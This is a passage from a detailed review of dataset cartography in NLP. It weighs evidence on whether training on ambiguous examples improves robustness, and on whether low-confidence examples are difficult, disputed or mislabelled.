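This problem was common in the field at the time. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. They found that for several tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, the test sets were too small for most attempted comparisons with the best models. According to *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand test examples. The number needed is inversely proportional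 to the square of the gap, so detecting a gain of 1.6 points would take fewer, but probably still more than a thousand.

NLI Diagnostics is larger, with 1,105 examples, but accuracy on it is closer to 50%, where sampling error is greatest. The standard error of each accuracy score is about 1.5 points, so the gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points are again only slightly larger than one standard error.

Reporting the best of three runs adds to the uncertainty. It raises scores more for training sets whose runs vary more, which can distort the gaps between them. Even if every training set's runs vary by the same amount, so that the gaps are right on average, each gap is still noisy. If the overall score varied by one point from seed to seed, the gap between two best-of-three scores would also vary by about one point.

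There is direct evidence on how much it varies. Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and tested it on the four categories of NLI Diagnostics, with five seeds. The standard deviations within a category ranged from 0.8 to 1.9 points. The overall score probably varies less, because it pools the categories, but the two sets of results also disagree by more than seeds can easily explain:

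- In the category that tests who did what to whom, Le Bras and colleagues' average after training on all of SNLI was 72.6%. Swayamdipta and colleagues' best run got 67.9%.
- In the category that needs world knowledge, a random third of SNLI beat the full dataset by 4.6 points in Le Bras and colleagues' runs and lost to it by 1.4 points in Swayamdipta and colleagues'.

These differences are at least twice as large as the gains from the ambiguous examples. The two teams shared two members and used the same model, training corpus and test, so the differences presumably come from training settings, which examples were drawn for the random third, and chance.

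Results on other hand-built tests of language models vary even more between runs. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge by overlapping words. Le Bras and colleagues trained five times on a random third of SNLI, and their results on one part of HANS had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports high variance between seeds on several tests of this kind. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), models with different pretraining seeds varied by nearly 20 points in accuracy on the HANS pairs where judging by word overlap gives the wrong answer. Swayamdipta and colleagues' three seeds changed only the fine-tuning, because all their runs started from the same copy of RoBERTa-large.

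QNLI is the strongest of the four cases. On Adversarial SQuAD, training on the ambiguous third scored an average of 2.2 points higher than training on the full dataset, or about 117 of the 5,324 examples. The standard error is about 0.5 points, and the standard deviations between seeds are 0.6 points or less. Several examples can come from the same passage, so the effective test size is smaller, but the gain is unlikely to be luck. However, the test covers only one kind of attack, a planted distractor sentence, and Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, found no such gain with a smaller model that had to extract the answers from SQuAD passages.

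Four gains together are also better evidence than any one alone. Swayamdipta and colleagues had predicted that ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples would be the most informative, so they did not just pick the best result from a long list. Still, the gains are small and two of them are on the same test set, so they support a general claim about robustness less strongly than "four out of four" suggests.

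### Is it ambiguity that helps?

Even if the gains are real, they might have little to do with high variability as such. On WSC, training on the hard-to-learn third gave 87.2%, which is 0.4 points, or two questions, below the ambiguous third. On Adversarial SQuAD the two differed by 0.6 points, and both were well above the full dataset. The difference is clearer in natural language inference, where the hard-to-learn third was only 0.2 to 0.3 points above the full dataset on NLI Diagnostics, while the ambiguous third was 1.7 to 1.9 points above it.

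The similar results on WinoGrande may partly reflect shared examples. WinoGrande has far fewer examples than SNLI in the hard-to-learn corner of its map, so the third with the lowest confidence must include many examples with middling confidence, which can have high variability. The low-confidence and high-variability thirds then largely overlap, so models trained on them should perform similarly. In SNLI, the corner is denser and some of its gold labels are plainly wrong, which may be why training on the hard-to-learn third works less well.

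Another explanation is that the gain comes from what these subsets leave out. The easy-to-learn region is the largest on every map, so the ambiguous third and the hard-to-learn third both exclude most of it. AFLite also excludes most of it, without using training dynamics, and training on its subset came within a point of training on the ambiguous third on WSC. Many of the excluded examples may be ones a model can answer from word associations, like the one about the lions and the predators. A model trained on fewer of them may be less likely to learn those associations.

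To test whether selecting for variability helps beyond removing the easy-to-learn examples, one could compare training on the ambiguous third with training on a random sample of the same size from the examples that aren't easy to learn. The 2020 experiments don't include this comparison. Their random third comes from the whole dataset, so most of its examples are easy to learn.

The effect of training only on easy-to-learn examples is better established than that of training only on ambiguous ones. On WinoGrande's 1,268 validation questions, a model trained on the easy-to-learn third of the data scored 9.3 points (about 118 questions) lower than one trained on the ambiguous third. It also scored 3.9 points lower than one trained on a random third, a gap of about three standard errors. Some of these differences may come from the validation set, which was filtered to remove predictable questions,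 but such a set is a fair test of whether a model can do more than answer predictable questions. A model trained only on questions it finds easy gets little practice on others, though it needs some easy questions to start learning at all.

### The cost of finding the subset

Training on a third of the data chosen from a map still requires a training run on the whole dataset, because that run produces the map. For WinoGrande, this means six epochs over about 40,000 questions, then six more over the 13,300 chosen ones, which is a third more computation than ordinary training. Stopping the first run early would reduce the total, and Swayamdipta and colleagues name more efficient maps as a task for future work.

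The method does not reduce annotation either, since a data map needs a gold label for every example. Finding the ambiguous third also requires training a model on all the data. On every in-distribution test in these experiments, that model either beat the one trained only on the ambiguous third or trailed it by at most 0.2 points.

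## Have ambiguous examples improved robustness in later studies?

When later researchers repeated the 2020 comparison on other tasks, training on the ambiguous third usually gave worse out-of-distribution results than training on a random third. The larger gains came from two projects that used training dynamics in other ways. One generated new examples from ambiguous ones, and the other trained a model on a whole dataset and then again on the examples that a simpler model had forgotten or never learned. Neither project tested the effect of high variability by itself, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from ambiguity.

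### The same comparison on other tasks

In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) tested compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Their main datasets, COGS and CFQ, pair sentences with formal versions of their meaning. In COGS, "A frog hopped" becomes a short logical formula, and in CFQ, a question about films becomes a database query. Both are synthetic, so they contain no annotators' mistakes. İnce and colleagues trained, without pretraining, a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

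Because the answers are long strings of tokens, İnce and colleagues computed confidence in three ways, using the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, their geometric mean, or the overlap between the model's output and the correct one. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, so a single low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more.

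Mandal fine-tuned ELECTRA-small, a smaller model than RoBERTa-large, on SQuAD, where the model picks out the answer to a question from a passage. The tests were AddSent and AddOneSent, two versions of Adversarial SQuAD. In one example, the model was asked in which year the Denver Broncos won their third Super Bowl. Adding a sentence about the "Dallas Buccaneers" winning a "Champ Bowl" in 1990 changed its answer from 2016 to 1990.

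Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, mainly study training data generated by language models, but they also applied the same selections to human-written data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-5, a set of film reviews graded from very negative to very positive, and tested it on Yelp reviews. They also trained models to tag parts of speech and to parse sentences by identifying which word depends on which.

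| Study | Training data | OOD test | Random third | Third chosen by variability | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| İnce and colleagues | CFQ | New combinations | 34.0 | 17.7 to 23.5 | 38.7 |
| İnce and colleagues | COGS | New combinations | 18.7 | 3.3 to 26.7 | 42.5 |
| Mandal | SQuAD | AddSent | 55.1 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| Mandal | SQuAD | AddOneSent | 66.0 | 63.5 | 70.3 |
| Lago and colleagues | SST-5 | Yelp | 56.6 | 50.3 and 53.0 | 57.1 |
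| Lago and colleagues | English tagging | Separate treebank | 93.5 | 92.1 and 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Lago and colleagues | English parsing | Separate treebank | 91.6 | 92.0 and 92.1 | 92.3 |

All scores are percentages. The SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps the correct one. The parsing scores are the share of words attached correctly. The ranges for CFQ and COGS cover the three ways of computing confidence. Lago and colleagues chose two subsets by variability, so their rows have two scores.

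On CFQ, the ambiguous third scored more than ten points below the random third, whichever way İnce and colleagues computed confidence. On COGS the result depended on the measure, and the only clear improvement, 26.7% against 18.7%, is not much larger than the standard deviation of the random third's score (6.7 points). The hard-to-learn third did far better than the ambiguous third. It scored between 45.4% and 53.5% on COGS, above the model trained on everything, and between 34.7% and 36.6% on CFQ, slightly above the random third. With subsets of half the data, the best hard-to-learn subset beat the full dataset by 4.7 points on CFQ and 10.7 on COGS.

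The contrast with SNLI may arise because SNLI contains wrong labels, whereas low-confidence examples in a synthetic dataset are correctly labeled but hard for the model. A small experiment on SNLI fits this account. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on different thirds of SNLI. Accuracy was 88.9% with the ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third and 89.8% with the full dataset. Replacing half of the ambiguous examples with hard-to-learn ones reduced accuracy to 40.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Bishnu and Gondoputro call their test out-of-distribution, but they used SNLI's own test set, so these scores don't measure robustness.

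Mandal's negative result is the most direct challenge to the 2020 findings, because Swayamdipta and colleagues had found one of their clearest gains on adversarial SQuAD passages. In Mandal's runs, training on the ambiguous third of the data scored 3.2 points lower than training on a random third on AddSent, and 2.5 points lower on AddOneSent. Training on the hard-to-learn third scored 1.4 points higher than the random third on AddSent and 0.5 lower on AddOneSent. Mandal trained each model once, so these gaps have no standard deviations, and gives no formula for computing confidence when the answer is a span of text. The captions for the two adversarial sets also appear to be swapped, since the full-data scores under each match the baseline for the other. The scores above are therefore labeled to match the baselines, not the captions.

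Mandal suggests that SQuAD's shortcuts are subtler than SNLI's, where contradictions often contain an explicit negation, and that SQuAD's training dynamics vary so much that the three groups are less distinct. Both are reasonable guesses, but Mandal tested neither.

On the film reviews, Lago and colleagues got nearly the reverse of the WinoGrande results. The third with the highest confidence scored 57.3% on Yelp, slightly above the random third, and the third with the highest correctness scored 58.9%, above the full dataset. One possible reason is that the line between "positive" and "very positive" is unclear. If the model keeps switching between a review's gold label and another one, the review may sit between two grades, and the model may not learn much from its label. Parsing is the only task in the table where both variability subsets beat the random third, by half a point or less.

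The results for reviews written by language models are too unstable to support either answer. With several subsets, the classifier scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp, which is chance with five labels. For reviews written by Llama 3.1, one variability subset gave 20.0% and the other 45.8%, compared with 38.6% for the random third.

### New examples modelled on ambiguous ones

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used ambiguous examples as patterns for new ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, made a data map and took seed examples from the most ambiguous quarter. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. Examples that are close in this way usually call for similar reasoning. They gave all five examples to GPT-3, a large language model, which wrote new pairs on the same pattern. In one seed,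 a 5% chance that a part has no defects implies a 95% chance that it has at least one. GPT-3 produced a pair in which 1% of seats are vacant and 99% are occupied.

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep only the most ambiguous of the new pairs, but these pairs had no gold labels and had not been used in training. So they ran each pair through the model checkpoints saved after each epoch, calculated the standard deviation of the probability for each of the three labels across checkpoints, and used the largest as an estimate of variability. They kept the half with the highest estimates. Two crowd workers then reviewed each remaining pair, and the final dataset has 107,885 pairs.

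A model trained on WANLI was more accurate than one trained on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-distribution tests, although MultiNLI is four times as large. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.7% on NLI Diagnostics and from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap. Gains ranged from 1.8 points to 28.7 points, with the largest on QNLI.

These gains are much larger than those of 2020, but they may not be due to ambiguity, because the pipeline also added new text, a language model and fresh human labels. Liu and colleagues did not test these parts separately, because each variation would have required collecting another dataset. The obvious control would be the same pipeline with randomly chosen seeds and no variability filter.

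Lago and colleagues give some reason to doubt that WANLI's ambiguous seeds did much. They asked several open-weight models to write training examples, and in one version of the prompt showed them ambiguous examples and asked for more. This had no consistent effect on the variability of the resulting examples. WANLI may have avoided this problem by filtering its generated examples, in which case the filtering mattered more than the seeds.

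The measured gain also depends on the baseline. On NLI Diagnostics, Liu and colleagues' MultiNLI model scored 3.5 points higher than the same kind of model Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on the same corpus. This difference between two ordinary training runs is larger than the 1.9 points gained in 2020 from choosing ambiguous examples.

WANLI's four largest gains are all on tests with only two labels, entailment and not entailment. On such a test, a model that predicts entailment too readily can lose many points, and a small change in that tendency can recover them. The MultiNLI model's 52.7% on QNLI looks like a failure of this kind.

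### A second round of training on forgotten examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, kept the whole dataset and added a second round of training. They looked for minority examples, which contradict a shortcut. In MultiNLI, for instance, a premise that shares many words with its hypothesis usually entails it, so a high-overlap pair with another label is a minority example.

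To find such examples without knowing the shortcut in advance, they trained a simple model that ignores word order. They called an example forgettable if this model never got it right, or got it right and later got it wrong. The forgettable group, 63,390 of MultiNLI's 392,703 training pairs, therefore combines many hard-to-learn examples with some ambiguous ones. In the full training set, entailment pairs had more word overlap on average than other pairs (0.33 against 0.22). Among the forgettable pairs they had less (0.26 against 0.30), the reverse of the shortcut.

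Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on all of MultiNLI, followed by three more on the forgettable pairs at a smaller learning rate. Average accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used 63,390 randomly chosen pairs instead, accuracy on HANS was only 63.6%, so extra training does not explain the gain.

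The method also improved accuracy on two other tasks. On PAWS, a set of question pairs with scrambled word order, accuracy at spotting paraphrases rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, a large improvement that still left the model wrong on more than half the pairs. On a fact-checking test designed to defeat models that ignore the evidence, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.0%.

There was no improvement on Adversarial NLI, on a collection of stress tests, or on the MultiNLI questions that are hard to answer from the hypothesis alone. For this last group, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried a different simple model that reads only the hypothesis. A second round of training on the examples this model forgot raised accuracy from 76.5% to 78.0%. The gain thus seems to depend on whether the simple model relies on the same shortcut that fails on the test.

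The first round of training was necessary. A BERT model trained only on BERT's own 17,748 forgettable pairs scored 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% for one trained on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on forgettable pairs scored 37.9% on HANS, which is worse than guessing. Training on small ambiguous subsets of WinoGrande failed similarly.

Some of the gain on HANS may also come from a shift in the best decision threshold. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already tell HANS entailments from non-entailments fairly well if it had to assign a very high probability to "entailment" before that answer was accepted. After the second round, the usual cut-off of 0.5 worked best. So the model may have learned to answer "entailment" less readily, more than it learned to reason about sentence structure.

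### Pruning and the worst-off group

If ambiguous or hard examples help because they contradict shortcuts, choosing more of them should produce a more robust model. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten image and text datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The study measured robustness by worst-group accuracy, which for Waterbirds is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

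They measured a subset's bias by how much more common a feature is within a class than in the subset overall:

bias level = the largest value of P(feature | class) / P(feature)

With equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, half of all the pictures show water, so the bias level of Waterbirds is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. A dataset with no shortcut has a bias level of 1.

Dharmasiri and colleagues scored the examples in five ways, none of which was variability. Three scores came from a trained model's behaviour, including how often it forgot an example, and two from distances between examples in a pretrained model's internal representation. Two of the three behavioural scores were good at picking out examples that contradict the shortcut on all five datasets with the most detailed comparison. The forgetting score was less consistent. Its average precision was 23.9% on Waterbirds, where random ordering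 gets 4.7%, but 35.9% on MetaShift, another image dataset, where random ordering gets 30.4%.

Some methods that favoured difficult examples produced subsets with a lower bias level, but models trained on those subsets were not reliably more robust. Subsets that gave similar average accuracy could differ greatly in worst-group accuracy. Very small subsets were especially risky because they could give high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy.

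Removing hard-to-learn examples has had some success, though on a different kind of test. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a model pretrained on program code, to detect security vulnerabilities. Removing 207 hard-to-learn functions raised the F1 score, which balances missed vulnerabilities against false alarms, from 0.485 to 0.588. Removing 207 random functions raised it to 0.536. Losing a random 2% or so of the training set should not help, so that rise of 0.051 probably reflects variation between runs, and the further gain from removing hard-to-learn functions is about the same size. Lan and colleagues also chose the best of eight epochs at which to identify the functions.

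They then used the 207 functions to steer active learning by discarding new candidates that resembled them. This beat standard active learning at the 5% significance level in six of ten comparisons across models, datasets and selection methods. Their tests probably overstate the significance, because they compare successive rounds of the same process, which are not independent.

Lan and colleagues tested only on data from the same sources as the training data and never trained on ambiguous functions separately. Their cut-offs also don't clearly separate hard-to-learn functions from ambiguous ones. They call a function hard-to-learn if its confidence is below 0.3 and its variability below 0.4, which is close to 0.46, the highest variability possible at a confidence of 0.3. A function with a confidence of 0.25 and a variability of 0.35 therefore counts as hard-to-learn, although a ranking by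 variability might put it among the most ambiguous.

### Shortcuts, boundaries or redundancy

Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that ambiguous examples lack the shortcut cues that easy ones carry. A model learns the shortcut early and gets the examples that contradict it wrong until later in training, so their variability is high. The results of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fit this explanation best, because accuracy rose where the forgotten examples contradicted the shortcut under test and stayed flat elsewhere. WANLI also has weaker cues than MultiNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MultiNLI, compared with about 33% by chance. But the pruning results of Dharmasiri and colleagues show that reducing the shortcut in the training data does not guarantee a robust model.

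Another explanation is that ambiguous examples lie near the decision boundary, the line between inputs that the model labels differently, and so constrain the line's position more than distant examples do. If this were the main reason, the best examples for improving BERT should be those that BERT itself is unsure about. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared BERT's own forgettable examples with those of the word-order-blind model, and the simpler model's examples helped BERT more on HANS (70.5% against 68.9%). The difference remained when they reduced the simpler model's set to the same size. This result counts against the boundary explanation and for the shortcut one, since a simple model can rely on little except shortcuts.

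Adding MultiNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on seven of the eight OOD tests, including a drop from 89.3% to 82.0% on HANS. This is hard to explain if the gain comes only from removing redundant easy examples, whatever replaces them, because redundant examples should do little harm beyond wasting computation. The model therefore seems to learn something unhelpful from MultiNLI's easy examples, which is further evidence for shortcuts. A model can still see easy examples and become more robust, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' model did after seeing all of them in the first round.

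Redundancy is harder to rule out for the 2020 results because they lack a control drawn only from examples that aren't easy to learn. One could separate the effects of shortcuts and closeness to the decision boundary more cleanly by dividing a dataset's ambiguous examples into those that follow a known shortcut and those that contradict it, then training separate models on equal numbers of each. If closeness to the boundary explains the benefit, both groups should help.

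### Where the effect has appeared

The clear out-of-distribution gains have come from pretrained models on classification tasks, mostly with sentence pairs, where a surface cue predicts the label in the training data and models that rely on it do worse on the test. The models also needed enough easy examples to learn the task, either in the chosen subset or in an earlier round of training. Even then, selecting only the ambiguous third of the training data gained one or two points, and larger gains required new data or a second round of training.

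Training on ambiguous examples has failed to improve robustness, or has reduced it, for a model trained from scratch on synthetic language, for graded sentiment, and for a small model extracting answers from passages. It has also failed to improve results on tests where models make errors by using a different shortcut from the one the selected examples contradict. These results do not identify a cause. Mandal's experiment, for example, differs from the successful QNLI one in task, model size and number of runs. Running RoBERTa-large on SQuAD with several seeds would show whether the task alone makes the gain disappear.

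## Are hard-to-learn examples difficult, disputed or mislabelled?

An example can have low confidence for at least three reasons. The gold label may be correct but too difficult for the model to work out. Competent people may disagree about the answer. The gold label may also be wrong, in which case the model scores badly when it gives the right answer. A researcher would want to keep a difficult question, collect more opinions on a disputed one and correct a mislabelled one, but all three can have the same confidence.

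WinoGrande has difficult, disputed and mislabelled questions. In one, a dog runs up to Leslie and away from Lawrence because one of them had soap for the dog's bath. The gold answer is Lawrence, and the reader has to know that many dogs dislike baths. In another, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot in the mornings and Samuel can't, and the question is who has to be at work at 10 am. The gold answer is Aaron, but Swayamdipta and colleagues consider Samuel equally plausible. In a third, Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed money poorly. The gold answer is Joel, which is plainly wrong.

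The dog question comes from the ambiguous region of the map and the other two from the hard-to-learn region. Swayamdipta and colleagues print six hard-to-learn examples from WinoGrande and SNLI. They reject the gold label of five, including an SNLI pair labelled a contradiction in which one sentence describes pedestrians walking down a street and the other says they are outside. The sixth is the snooze-button question. None of the six is simply a difficult question with the right label, but we can't infer how common each kind is from six hand-picked examples.

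### Flipping labels on purpose

To test whether wrong labels lead to low confidence, Swayamdipta and colleagues switched the gold answer to the other option for 1% of WinoGrande's training questions, about 400. They chose these from the easy-to-learn region, where existing mistakes are least likely, then retrained RoBERTa-large and made a new map. The flipped questions moved to lower confidence, and some also moved to higher variability.

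They then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped questions from confidence alone, using equal numbers of flipped and unflipped questions. It made no mistakes on a test set built the same way. A classifier that used only variability reached an F1 score of 70%. Variability is less useful here because a model that gives a wrong label a low probability in every epoch has low variability on that question, just as it does on an easy one.

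The confidence classifier was then run on the original data, with no added errors. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande questions and about 15,000 of SNLI's more than 500,000 pairs. Two members of the team re-annotated samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels or the classifier's output.

| Dataset | Flagged examples | Mislabelled or ambiguous among flagged | Mislabelled or ambiguous among unflagged |
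|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | about 15,000 | 76% | 4% |

"Ambiguous" has its everyday meaning here, that the re-annotators could not settle on an answer. The percentages therefore combine wrong labels with disputed ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many there were of each. The WinoGrande figure also rests on very few questions. Swayamdipta and colleagues say they drew 50 examples from each group, but the flagged group had only 31.

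Low confidence is a good sign that something is wrong with a label, but it is less good at finding all the bad labels. If the 4% rate held for the whole unflagged part of SNLI, that part would contain about 21,000 problem pairs, compared with about 11,000 in the flagged part. In WinoGrande, the unflagged part would contain about 5,000 and the flagged part about 20. These estimates are rough, since 4% of a sample of 50 is two pairs, but most of the problem examples may well be among those the classifier doesn't flag.

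Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande and retraining made little difference to performance, as we would expect from removing only 31 questions, or 0.08% of the training set.

### Random mistakes and human mistakes

Randomly corrupted labels are easier to find than the mistakes people make. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compares data-map confidence with many other detection methods on nine text datasets, three with randomly corrupted labels and six with human errors. It scores each method by average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every wrong label above every correct one, and roughly equals the share of wrong labels if the ranking is random.

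About 4.8% of the labels are wrong in both ATIS, which contains travel queries, and CoNLL-2003, which contains news articles with the names of people, places and organisations marked. The errors in ATIS are random, and data-map confidence finds them with an average precision of 0.98. The errors in CoNLL-2003 were made by human annotators and later corrected by other researchers, and there the average precision is 0.14. On film reviews with 2% of labels wrong, it is 0.25. Confidence still does much better than chance on these datasets, and in many cases about as well as the best alternatives, but its perfect score in the 2020 flipping experiment is weak evidence of how well it finds real annotation errors.

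Some mislabelled examples are easy to learn because annotators make the same mistake repeatedly. In CoNLL-2003, annotators labelled sports teams sometimes as places and sometimes as organisations. These inconsistencies made up about three quarters of the errors that most error-detection methods missed, but only half of those that most methods found. A model can learn a repeated mistake just as it learns a correct rule. It then gives the wrong label a high probability, which puts the example in the easy-to-learn region.

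### When annotators disagree

SNLI's development set has five labels for each pair, so Swayamdipta and colleagues could compare a pair's position on the map with how much annotators agreed on its label. They trained RoBERTa-large on the training and development sets together, showing it only the majority label. To measure agreement, they checked whether each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four, breaking ties at random, and averaged the results.

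The umbrella pair scores 0.6 because the three annotators who chose neutral agree with the majority of the others, while the one who chose entailment and the one who chose contradiction don't. A pair with four votes for one label and one for another scores 0.8. A pair that splits three to two scores only 0.3 on average, because each of the three majority voters faces a two-two tie among the others.

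High-confidence pairs had high annotator agreement, and low-confidence pairs often had low agreement. Swayamdipta and colleagues show this in a coloured grid without a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how strong the link is. It may be a little stronger than the grid suggests, because SNLI leaves out pairs with no majority label, which are the most disputed.

Once a pair's confidence was known, its variability added little information about agreement. Near the top and bottom of the map, this is partly because variability can mathematically take only a narrow range of values there. At middling confidence, variability can differ more, but it partly reflects when the model learned an example, as with example D. People may agree completely about the answer whether the model learned it early or late.

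Swayamdipta and colleagues draw the same distinction as Seedat and colleagues, under other names. They use human agreement as a proxy for intrinsic (aleatoric) uncertainty and associate variability with model (epistemic) uncertainty. The division is imperfect because low confidence can also come from the model's limitations, as in the example of the bag-of-words model and the dog chasing a man.

People also find it hard to separate disagreement from error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 MultiNLI pairs that people were already known to label differently, and to write an explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators anonymously judged all the explanations, including their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reasons for it. By this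 standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors.

In one pair, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own explanations. The other two chose neutral, because the highest price can't be inferred from a low one. The pair looked disputed after the first round but merely difficult after the second. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical framework to the same annotations, which make it possible to estimate each pair's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

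Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether training dynamics could find the 129 errors. They trained DistilRoBERTa on all the labels and ranked the labels by its confidence, lowest first. Average precision was 22.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random order and 31.3% for GPT-4, which also saw the explanations. Of the 100 labels with the lowest confidence, about 24 were errors. Most of the rest were valid labels for pairs with more than one valid answer, and between 18 and 30 had nothing wrong with them. The model trained on only 500 pairs, so a larger training set might give better results.

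Confidence was much more useful when combined with human votes. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them gave an average precision of 40.8%, and using confidence to break the many ties raised it to 50.4%. This beat every single method in the comparison, including the best method based on the annotators' judgments of each other's explanations (46.5%).

### Ambiguous digits

The link between confidence and human uncertainty also depends on where the labels come from. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) used images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, which contains images that a neural network made by blending two digits and that another model labelled. The study recruited 480 people, with an average of six annotating each image, and they answered "yes", "no"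 or "unsure" for each of the ten digits.

The new majority label differed from the original one for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small neural networks on different versions of the labels and made data maps from the last five epochs. One of the networks, trained on the new majority labels, tended to be less confident on images that more annotators were unsure about, although those labels did not record the annotators' uncertainty. The correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.36 on MNIST and −0.38 on Ambiguous-MNIST.

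Training on the full spread of human answers gave stronger correlations, −0.71 and −0.72. This is partly due to the setup, because the labels then split the probability between digits where annotators were unsure.

With the original, model-generated labels for Ambiguous-MNIST, the correlation was only −0.10. None of the images that people disagreed about fell into the hard-to-learn region. A data map would therefore not flag these labels, although people would change a third of them. LeNet, another of the networks, matched the generated labels on 88% of the disputed test images but the human majority on only 56%. The labels followed a pattern that a network could learn, as with the sports teams in CoNLL-2003, but not the one people see. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that this result concerns one way of generating labels for simple images.

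### When the data leave something out

A label can also be correct and undisputed even when the input doesn't contain enough information to predict it. This is common in medical records, where two patients with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Seedat and colleagues found many such patients in their Ambiguous group. Their Hard group contained severely ill patients who survived and less ill patients who died, though these outcomes were recorded correctly and no expert would dispute them.

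Seedat and colleagues tested the role of missing information by training models on records of seriously ill hospital patients, adding features one at a time from the least to the most closely related to the outcome. As they added the useful features, the Ambiguous group shrank and the Easy group grew, while the groups based on variability hardly changed in size. Adding patients did not have the same effect, and could even increase the share of ambiguous patients, because a larger dataset has more pairs with matching records but different outcomes.

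Text has a similar problem. The snooze-button question might have a clear answer if the sentence included how far Aaron and Samuel live from work. Without that information, more annotators would only give a better estimate of how people guess.

### Telling difficult examples from mislabelled ones

The order of a model's predictions may help to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) starts from entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels and ignores the gold label. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50 whichever label is gold. On skin images, a mole wrongly labelled as melanoma and a correctly labelled but difficult mole had almost the same entropy throughout training.

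Difficult and mislabelled examples differ in how often the model's top answer matches the given label. For most easy images it matches throughout training, for difficult ones it matches some of the time, and for most mislabelled ones it never does. By this rule, example B, where the model matched the label in three of six epochs, is probably difficult, and example C, where it never did, is probably mislabelled. But these are only tendencies, and a correctly labelled question that is far too hard for the model would show the same pattern as C.

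Any cut-off for removing bad labels therefore involves a trade-off between discarding difficult examples with correct labels and keeping wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) proposes an addition to existing selection methods that is meant to recover the difficult examples.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also gives evidence that high loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. It uses preference data, in which each example is a pair of answers and the label says which one is better. Difficult examples reduced the trained model's performance, and the drop remained when the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest validation loss were flipped to test whether wrong labels were the cause. This is a blunt test, because flipping only helps if more than half of the labels are wrong. If a third of them were wrong, flipping would make two thirds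 wrong. Still, the result counts against the idea that the difficult examples were mostly mislabelled.

### Filtering with data maps and with Confident Learning

Confident Learning is a widely used alternative to data maps for finding label errors. It splits the training set into parts and predicts label probabilities for each part using a model trained only on the other parts. It then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average predicted probability of that label among the examples that carry it.

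If the threshold for "not entailment" is 0.6 and an example labelled "entailment" gets a probability of 0.7 for "not entailment", Confident Learning flags the label as a possible error. A data map uses predictions on the examples the model trains on, so it can miss a wrong label that the model has memorised. Confident Learning avoids this by using predictions on held-out examples, but each of its models trains on less data.

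Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, compared the two methods on three Russian datasets, using a Russian version of BERT. For each method, they removed the examples it flagged, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over the labels.

| Dataset | Method | Examples removed (%) | F1, all data | F1 after filtering | F1 after random removal |
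|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123 examples) | Confident Learning | 3.75 | 93.53 | 93.20 | 93.25 |
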